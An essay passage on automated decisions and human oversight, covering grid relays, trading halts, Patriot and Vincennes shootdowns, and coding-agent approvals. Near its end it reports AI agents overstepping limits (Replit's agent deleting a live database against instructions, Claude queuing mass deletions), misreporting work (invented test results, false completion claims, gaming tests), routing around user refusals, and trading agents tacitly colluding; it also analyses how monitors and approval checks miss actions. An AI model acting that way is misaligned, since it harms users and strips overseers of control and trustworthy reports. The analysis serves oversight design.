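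Many of the later disconnections probably followed the rules. Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kV, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. This left a margin of at most 5 kV between the highest permitted grid voltage and the voltage above which a plant could disconnect. According to a section of the final report reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. A relay with the standard one-second delay would therefore have disconnected its plant correctly.

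The emergency systems also worked as designed. When generation falls short, the grid's frequency drops and relays cut off customers to restore the balance. But customers' equipment can absorb reactive power too, so disconnecting it does not fix high voltage and can make it worse. Once Spain and Portugal had fallen out of step with the rest of Europe, the lines to France disconnected and kept the failure from spreading.

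The panel could not say exactly how many disconnections were mistakes. It explained, in a passage quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), that plant owners had no fault recordings for many of the early disconnections and that some clocks were not synchronised well enough to establish the order of events.

Responsibility is still in dispute. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's grid, blamed three losses of generation on "defective trips", meaning disconnections that shouldn't have happened. The expert panel found no single cause. The causes it listed include weak voltage control and the manual reactors, which were partly Red Eléctrica's responsibility. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that Spain's regulator has calculated its first fines, for minor breaches. The regulator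 has classed three cases as very serious, including one against Red Eléctrica's parent company.

### Limits for one machine and for many

Knight's router needed a limit on its total trading. Knight had restricted the price of some individual orders, much as Boeing limited each MCAS command but not the repeated ones. The account that filled up on 1 August had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop new orders. At the average rate of trading that morning, the account would have reached $2 million in about a second. A limit that automatically blocked orders would have kept the loss small, and so would a check that the router wasn't sending more orders than it had received. An SEC rule already required brokers to have automatic limits, and Knight had broken it. An off switch is a useful backup if staff have permission to use it before they understand the fault.

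Limits like these would not have stopped the Iberian blackout, because every relay already limited the damage to its own plant. Tighter limits could have made things worse by disconnecting plants sooner. Similarly, the trading firms' automatic pauses in 2010 protected each firm but left the market without buyers. Applying Miehling and colleagues' condition of bounded risk to one agent at a time is therefore not enough. Someone also has to work out what happens if all the agents reach their limits together.

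*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) takes this approach in simulations of a model grid with 2,000 connection points, which is not a copy of the Spanish one. Each type of equipment has a protection setting taken from published standards. The researchers applied three changes like those that preceded the Spanish cascade but did not force any plant to disconnect. The disconnections and the separation from the neighbouring grid followed from the standard settings. Faulty relays made the real blackout more likely, but a grid can apparently collapse without them.

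One remedy is to stagger the settings. Suppose ten plants all disconnect at 435 kV and each disconnection raises the voltage by 1 kV. If the voltage reaches 435, all ten disconnect and raise it to 445. If the plants' thresholds are instead 435, 437, 439 and so on, the first disconnection raises the voltage to 436 and the cascade stops. Germany used this idea after engineers realised that its solar panels all had to switch off if the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. By 2011 this could have removed more power at once than the 3,000 MW the European grid held in reserve, and from 2012 the government required owners of larger systems to change their settings. Staggering works only if the equipment can tolerate the higher thresholds. Spain's relays also had varied settings, but some were too low.

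Ideally, each machine's reaction reduces the disturbance. The expert panel wants wind and solar plants to adjust their reactive power to the voltage, absorbing more as it rises. It also recommends switching reactors automatically. People should hand over this decision because the deadline is short, the voltage shows at once whether the action worked, and operators can reverse it. A fixed rule would probably be enough. The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

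Grid operators also need to see the whole system, including rooftop solar. The panel recommends checking every unexpected disconnection on ordinary days, because doing so may reveal a badly set relay months before it contributes to a blackout.

### Whether circuit breakers work

A market circuit breaker halts trading after a large price move so people have time to check what is happening. The five-second pause in 2010 is the most famous success, though nobody knows what would have happened without it. FIA, a futures industry association, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal after the pause, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

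In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule to halt trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The rule at first covered only stocks in the S&P 500 (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath studied halts of this kind on Nasdaq and found that they tended to break price trends and helped traders settle on a price. However, prices became more volatile after the halts, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

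Many trading halts at once can themselves cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. A fund's value depends on the shares it holds, so traders struggled to price funds while some of those shares weren't trading.

A circuit breaker can also encourage selling. If traders expect a halt when the market has fallen by 5%, those who fear being stuck with their shares have a reason to sell at 4%, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a system that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on 4 January. On 7 January it reached the 7% limit about two minutes after trading resumed from the first halt, and the whole trading day lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the system that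 evening.

China's experience suggests a magnet effect, but investors also had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency. In March 2020, US markets fell far enough to trigger a 15-minute halt on four days, but never reached the next threshold. A working group of US exchanges and other firms found no significant magnet effect in those falls. The exchanges were judging their own system, but the difference from China makes sense because the US thresholds are further apart. They are set at 7% and 13%, so the market is still some way from the second when trading resumes after the first halt, whereas China's were only two percentage points apart.

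### Whether AI trading agents would behave alike

The programs and relays in these failures mostly followed rules that people had written. Agents that learn might cope better with an unusual market, but they might also all react the same way if firms train them on the same data or build them on the same few models. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that this could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify shocks. It also said an agent might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged regulators to test how financial firms would cope with a market shock caused by AI. Neither committee pointed to a crash that AI agents had caused.

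The experimental evidence is mixed. In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information than people do and were less likely to copy earlier traders, although they could be led to follow the crowd when told to maximise profit. This is reassuring about imitation, but it doesn't settle the Bank of England's concern, because many copies of one model could still sell at the same moment by reacting to the same news, even if they ignored each other.

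In market simulations by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, trading agents trained by reinforcement learning came to trade less aggressively against one another, which kept their profits high. The agents couldn't communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed this behaviour.

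## Air defence: no time to deliberate and no way to undo

Air defence is the hardest case for the rule that Miehling and colleagues propose, because its decisions are urgent and nobody can reverse a missile strike on an aircraft, whereas exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the Flash Crash. Air defence also has no safe default like a car's braking in its lane.

The accidents below involved automated systems rather than AI agents. These systems compared an object's flight path and other features with preset criteria and did not learn.

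### How much time there is

Iraq's Al Hussein missiles took six to seven minutes to reach their targets, and its shorter-range Al Samoud missiles took three to four, according to MIT OpenCourseWare slides (2004) on the Patriot, a US Army missile-defence system.

The crew gets only part of that time. Suppose a missile flies for 180 seconds, the radar takes the first 60 to detect it and predict where it will land, and the interceptor must launch 40 seconds before impact to meet the missile high enough. That leaves the crew 80 seconds to decide. All these figures except the flight time are invented.

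| Step | One missile | Two missiles, one after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 5 s | 10 s |
| Understand | 30 s | 60 s |
| Decide | 15 s | 30 s |
| Act | 5 s | 10 s |
| Total | 55 s | 110 s |
| Time until the last useful shot | 80 s | 80 s |

In a saturation attack, the attacker sends more missiles than the defenders can consider one by one. A person could approve the shot at one missile, but the second shot would then come too late.

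Even a single missile can be too fast for a person to deliberate. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, skimming the sea at 300 metres per second, the missile arrives in 83 seconds. At three times that speed, it arrives in 28. In that time the radar still has to confirm the track and the interceptor has to fly out, so a person would have a few seconds at most to decide.

### Approving a shot and vetoing one

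John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with the Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in a 2017 report for the think tank CNAS that the system has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode a person approves each shot and so is, in Hobbs and Li's terms, in the loop. In automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it, which puts the person on the loop.

The two modes differ most when the crew does nothing, so the choice between them determines which mistake the crew risks when time runs out. If the crew is confused or late, a missile gets through in semi-automatic mode, whereas a mistaken shot goes ahead in automatic mode.

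### The Patriot in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. It received no reply, and the crew fired, killing both people on the Tornado. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

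The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry said the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

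The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own investigation found the crew had followed the existing procedures.

A person approved the shot that destroyed the Tornado. Nothing on the display gave the crew reason to doubt the computer, and they had few other sources to check it against. Automation bias may have contributed, but even a sceptical crew would have struggled to find contrary evidence in a minute.

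On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the events in *Army of None* (2018). A commander who saw an apparent missile told the crew to ready the launchers, but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself once the launchers were ready. The commander and crew could have stopped it, but didn't realise they needed to.

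A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, also judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The two shootdowns were one mistake per 20,500 sorties, but they were also two of 11 engagements, which matches the 18% friendly-fire rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low misclassification rate makes a large share of the shots wrong.

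The task force thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which did not occur in this war, and it recommended giving operators more control. That requires operators who can follow the whole air picture. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that some of the necessary skills had "atrophied" during 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles.

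### What people did on the USS Vincennes

A fair comparison between the Patriot and human decision-makers has to allow for human mistakes. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. The captain had a little under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship's missiles destroyed the airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people on board.

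The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft, but people identified it and chose to fire. Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role in the incident. The ship had repeatedly warned the airliner by radio, but mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

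Better use of the machine's data might have prevented the disaster, but an automatic system might still have fired, since the aircraft was approaching a ship in combat and did not answer.

The crew also had reason to fear waiting too long. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit another US ship in the Gulf, the Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's crew never fired at the missiles, and the ship's automatic defensive gun was on standby.

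The expected-loss test shows how sure a crew should be before firing. Let p be the probability that the object is a real threat, M the deaths if a real threat gets through, and F the deaths if the crew shoot down something harmless. Firing loses fewer lives on average if

p > F / (F + M)

The MIT slides estimate that a missed ballistic missile could kill thousands of people, and that hitting a friendly military aircraft could kill fewer than ten. If a miss would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill two, firing makes sense when the chance that the threat is real is at least 0.2%. If a miss would kill 37 people, as on the Stark, and a mistaken shot would kill 290 people on an airliner, the crew would need to be 89% sure.

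This calculation treats all deaths alike and assumes that the interceptor always works. Still, it shows why training people to fire early can make sense against ballistic missiles but be disastrous near an air route. The right threshold for firing depends on what other aircraft may be nearby, which commanders can often find out before the emergency.

### The US directive and its exception

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive allows such weapons but requires realistic testing and training, and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again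 before use.

Supervised systems that protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles don't need that senior review if they defend against attacks that are time-critical or would overwhelm the defences. An operator must be able to intervene to stop an engagement, and the system may not select people as targets. The 2023 version added a similar exception for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The directive's other requirements still apply, including the duty to exercise judgment.

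Officials have sometimes described the policy as stricter than it is. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy. In 2026 a defence official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human operator had always been in the loop under the directive. That is true of supervised automatic fire only if "in the loop" includes someone who watches and can object. Just Security warns that people routinely confuse operator-supervised systems with other kinds of autonomous weapon, and that this could lead to dangerous oversights.

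Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. It urged the department to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers. It also wants prohibitions written into law, which a department cannot change as easily as its own policy.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the policy within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued the new version. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the task as a rewrite and reports that an earlier order implied the department would reassess its existing restraints.

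### Whether a veto lasting seconds is control

Defenders of automatic interception argue that missiles can arrive too fast and in too great a number for a crew to approve each interception. If two missiles arrive and the crew have time to consider only one, requiring approval lets the other through. Defenders can add that the targets are usually machines, that an interceptor protects people who cannot get out of the way, and that people make mistakes under pressure, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

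Critics reply that operators may have a veto they cannot use in practice. After studying air defence systems, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued in 2021 that automation had gradually reduced operators to a minimal role in specific decisions to fire, without anyone openly deciding that this was acceptable. An operator with ten seconds to object must notice the target, understand why the system chose it, find a reason for doubt and press a button. Most will let the shot go ahead, and it would be misleading to say afterwards that they decided to fire.

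The Tornado case suggests that information can matter as much as time. The crew had a minute, but the display repeated the computer's mistake. A veto is useful if the operator has an independent source of information, such as a link to headquarters or a second radar. Without one, a longer veto period mostly gives the operator more time to agree with the computer. In this case, though, waiting would probably have let the computer correct itself.

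Critics also worry about accountability. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army platoon in Afghanistan and authorising fire at the wrong location, which wounded two of his own soldiers. Radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners had all pointed to the same conclusion. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. The British inquiry into the Tornado instead listed eight contributory factors in the criteria, training, planning and aircraft.

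A human decision doesn't guarantee accountability either. The United States paid compensation to the families of the airliner's victims, but the Navy punished no member of the Vincennes's crew. By the standard that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose, responsibility for shooting down the Tornado should lie mainly with those who wrote the criteria, trained the crew and deployed the battery without its communications gear. They had far more control over the outcome than the crew, who had one minute to decide.

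Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor. He objects to using them in close ground combat, where soldiers must judge intent among civilians. The distinction is sensible, but airspace is simple only when the defenders know who is using it, and both the Tornado and the Iranian airliner were misidentified in flight.

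### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the operator cannot predict (Jurist, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). Since 2021 it has also proposed restricting all other autonomous weapons, including limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the situations of use. A defensive system that fires only at missiles could therefore remain legal under its proposal.

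The ICRC (2026) asked states to use a November 2026 conference in Geneva to start negotiating a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) said that the draft elements already captured much of the common ground, but that a binding agreement would need several more elements.

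The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's 128 parties act by consensus, and that opponents included the United States, which favoured voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law was enough. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The parties instead gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to write an "instrument", and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC said it regretted the outcome.

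### Moving the judgment earlier

Directive 3000.09 and the ICRC's proposal both let people exercise some of their judgment before an attack. The directive requires an autonomous weapon to finish its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. The accidents show how much such limits could help.

**Target type.** Before the Tornado took off, people had set the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile, and those criteria were bad. The people who set them had much longer than a minute to do so, and could have tested them against recorded flights of friendly aircraft. Narrow criteria work best for ballistic missiles, whose paths differ greatly from an airliner's. They work less well for missiles that fly like aircraft, and they don't help when the radar shows something that isn't there.

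The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights, but the British inquiry said it might have taken a different route if the planners had considered where the Patriots were. On the Vincennes, a stricter rule for aircraft on civil air routes might have saved the airliner. An enemy who learned of the rule could fly the same route, so the crew would have had to accept some extra danger.

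Nine missiles in 30 days do not justify leaving a system in automatic mode all month. Commanders could permit the mode only while they expect a heavy attack, and make the permission expire unless someone renews it. But a surprise attack may then come while the system is switched off, just as the Stark was attacked while its gun was on standby.

The right limits depend on conditions that can change. The battery that shot down the Tornado had authority to defend itself, which might have been reasonable with a full air picture, but it didn't have one. Commanders should decide in advance how much authority a battery loses when its communications or identification equipment fails, much as Oktenli proposes for satellites with poor data.

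The case for automatic fire is strong when missiles are too fast or too numerous for a person to handle, their flight paths are distinctive, and commanders have kept other aircraft away. It is weak when the target is a single, ambiguous aircraft in shared airspace, even if the crew have only a minute. The crew then need better information and clear orders about how much risk to accept, and the commander who gives those orders should be accountable for them.

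## Software agents: incident response and routine approvals

*The World Won't Wait* (2026), a study of AI agents playing video games, reports that GPT-6.1-sol, a leading OpenAI language model, takes about 19 seconds per response. An air-defence crew with one minute to decide could therefore get about three answers from it. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 264 metres in 19 seconds.

A language-model agent is a language model with tools that let it act on computers, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. It pursues the goal in the user's instructions and chooses each step after reading the result of the last one. It therefore fits the definition of functional agency used by Miehling and colleagues more closely than TCAS or an automatic brake does. The user can usually interrupt it, and whoever runs the computer system can withdraw its access.

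### How long an agent takes

An agent usually calls the model several times before it finishes a task. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) gives a rough formula for the total time:

T ≈ N × (t_model + t_tool + t_net)

N is the number of calls, and the other terms are the times each call takes for the model, the tool and the network. If an agent makes 12 calls, each taking 19 seconds for the model, 5 for the tool and 1 for the network, the task takes 300 seconds, or five minutes.

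*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. By January 2026, about one stretch of work in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

Many tests don't account for this delay because the simulated world pauses while the model works. In *The World Won't Wait*, GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev, a faster decision model, in five of the six types of game when the games paused for each answer. If the game keeps running, a character such as Mario repeats its last action until the next answer arrives, and may run into an enemy before then.

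A fast controller can handle the parts of a task that can't wait. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a shooting game in which an agent using GPT-6-sol typically took more than five seconds per decision and hit an average of 0.43 enemies per game. In another setup, a small language model picked a target about once a second, while fixed rules aimed and fired. Every shot hit, but this accuracy came from the rules rather than the model.

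An agent also needs a default action in case the model's answer comes too late. In an example from *Late but Valuable* (2026), the agent used the default when the deadline was short and the model's better answer when it was longer. Language-model agents are therefore best suited to decisions with deadlines of minutes or more, especially if there is too much evidence for a person to read in that time.

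### Responding to an incident

Incident response is a good example of a task to hand to AI agents. Staff detect a problem in a computer system, isolate the affected part to stop the damage from spreading, and then repair it. In cyber defence, they might notice a login from an unusual place, cut the affected computer off from the network, remove the intruder's programs and fix the flaw that let the intruder in. In computer operations, they might notice a sudden rise in failed payments, send customers to another server and undo the software change that caused the failures.

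The deadline for isolation depends on how quickly an intruder moves from the first computer to others. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported in 2026 that criminal intruders had taken an average of 29 minutes to do this in 2025, down from 48 minutes a year earlier. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells automated defences and sees only some intrusions, but the trend makes it harder to rely on a person who has other alerts to deal with. The times in this example are invented:

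| Step | Human analyst | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 1 min | 1 min |
| Present | 10 min | 0 min |
| Understand | 15 min | 4 min |
| Decide | 3 min | 0.5 min |
| Act | 2 min | 0.5 min |
| Total | 31 min | 6 min |

The agent would respond in time to stop the average intruder, but the analyst would be slightly too late. Only a fixed rule or a very fast specialised model could stop the 27-second intrusion. The rule could isolate the computer at once, and the agent could then investigate and reconnect it if the alarm was false.

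Fast models can also sort problems by urgency. *System1-Arena* (2026) shows Jev rating a software vulnerability by assigning probabilities to fixed severity levels, with 76% for one level and 19% for another. If such probabilities prove accurate, a company can set a threshold below which the system must refer the case to a slower model or a person.

The expected-loss test works here much as it does in air defence. Let C be the cost of cutting the computer off and L the loss if an intrusion spreads from it. If isolation always stops the intruder, it is worthwhile when the probability of an intrusion is

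p > C / L

Suppose isolating a laptop costs £200 in lost work, and an intrusion that spreads from it costs £500,000. Isolation is worthwhile if the chance of an intrusion is above 0.04%. If isolating a payment server costs £300,000 and an intrusion there costs £2 million, the threshold is 15%. An automated rule can therefore isolate laptops on weak evidence, but should isolate payment servers only on much stronger evidence. In a hospital, isolating an uncompromised system could delay treatment, so staff should decide in advance which machines the rule may isolate.

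Security software can also do great harm when there is no attack. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company sends out this type of update quickly to keep up with new methods of attack. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The harm was so large because every copy of the software received the same fault at about the same time.

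Evidence that agents can repair software is encouraging. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automated systems, many of which relied on language models. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them, taking an average of 45 minutes. That would be too slow to contain most intrusions but fast enough for repairs once the affected computers are isolated.

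Diagnosing a fault in a running system may be harder. In ITBench, a set of tests that IBM researchers published in early 2025, agents resolved only 13.8% of the operations incidents. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is a poor guide to their current ability. Neither test measured how often an agent would shut down a healthy system, which matters at least as much as how often it finds the fault.

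An agent with broad access can cause an incident of its own. Inside Anthropic, Claude once tried to stop programs across about 2,000 pods (small groups of programs that run together). It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. A cap on how many machines an agent may stop in an hour would limit the harm even if such a check failed.

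People can respond slowly even when detection is quick. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which the company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Faster detection could have saved at most 15 minutes, but permission to pause the agent before investigating might have saved much more. Knight Capital's staff also looked for the fault before stopping the router.

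Many alarms at once could make the delay far longer. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, note that Anthropic's staff review about 50 records of its agents' work a week. If one incident produced 5,000 alarms, reviewing them at that rate would take almost two years. Reviewers could work faster in an emergency, but probably not fast enough to keep up with agents that are still acting.

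### What people approve

Most of what software agents do is routine. Claude Code used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic put the figure at 97% in August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. If 3% of requests deserved refusal, users who judged every request correctly would also approve 97%.

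To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Mackworth's volunteers also got worse during a long watch, but they missed far fewer signals.

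Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a person after the check would have raised the total to 89.6%. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also paid for the study, in which its own product did better. But these factors are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

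Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Careful code review doesn't make up for careless approval, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

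Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. People who use agents more may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative of all developers, and people may misjudge their own habits.

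### When approval stops being oversight

Approving an action is oversight only if the person understands what the action will do and would refuse a bad one. Many approval requests don't give them the information they need. A command to run a setup file, for example, can look ordinary whatever the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of the 105, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, they had approved a request that didn't explain its effects.

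Asking a person to approve actions more often can make oversight less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that asks a reviewer five times with one that asks hundreds of times and has tired the reviewer by the time a malicious action appears. The comparison uses a model of fatigue, not an experiment, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. If a guard refers 90% of dangerous actions to a person, among so many harmless ones that the person catches only 5% of the dangerous ones referred, together they stop 4.5% of all dangerous actions. If the guard refers only 50%, but asks so rarely that the person catches 17% of those, they stop 8.5%.

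Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent carried on in another way. The person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had meant to set. It would be better if a refusal covered what the command was meant to achieve as well as the command itself.

Users already seem to pay more attention to larger choices. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but plans are fewer and easier to judge than single commands. Asking people to approve the plan, and any step that can't be undone, is therefore a better use of their attention than asking about every command.

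Experienced users choose to hand over more routine approvals. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, though the data don't show whether they step in at the right moments.

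Most single actions do little harm. Claude judged that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions in the same study were irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions, and a good rule would treat them differently from the rest.

### What automatic approval misses

Auto mode allows read-only actions and edits inside the project without examining them, because the user can review and undo such edits. For riskier actions, a second model provides an independent check, which the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked. This model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a misleading explanation can't get a dangerous command approved.

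The check first runs a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, and then the model reasons more carefully about whatever the filter has flagged. Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real ones in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

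The second stage cuts needless blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but lets more dangerous actions through. Designers of automatic brakes face the same trade-off. A needless block usually causes a software agent little disruption because it can look for a safer method, which is a good reason to use stricter settings where the possible harm is large.

In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the model recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The instruction didn't say who could decide on such a drastic step, so this is a dispute about residual control rights. If a step is irreversible and not urgent, the agent should ask.

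Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

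### Passing the tests without doing the work

Software tests provide a pass-or-fail metric within minutes, but they check only what their author thought of. Suppose an agent has to write a program that calculates delivery prices, and the tests cover three addresses. A program that stores those three prices would pass every test and give nearly every customer the wrong price. An agent that tries only to pass the tests has no reason to prefer a program that calculates prices correctly.

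Automatic tests can make AI agents look much more useful to software developers than they are. In March 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that maintainers of well-known software projects, asked to review changes written by AI agents, would have rejected roughly half of those that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so current agents may do better.

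The agent's own report is an even weaker metric. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes how Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent had earlier invented data and test results, and after the deletion it wrongly reported that nobody could recover the database.

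Other problems appear too late for any test to catch. In the same survey, 65% of developers said code had become more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. Passing tests is therefore a proxy for good software. It becomes more reliable if the agent can't see or change some of the tests and a person regularly checks a sample of the finished work.

### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

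*Designing Decision Rights for AI* proposes a simple matrix that companies can use to divide decisions. The matrix sorts them by how clearly the data determine the answer, which the paper calls ambiguity, and by how much harm a wrong answer would do. The paper comes from MIT CISR, a research centre that studies how businesses use information technology, and takes its examples from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company.

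| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate, for example when selecting customers for a marketing campaign | Consequential: automate within strict limits, for example when upgrading a customer's plan |
| High ambiguity | Exploratory: let AI suggest options, for example for advertisements | Strategic: people lead, for example when balancing network reliability against power costs |

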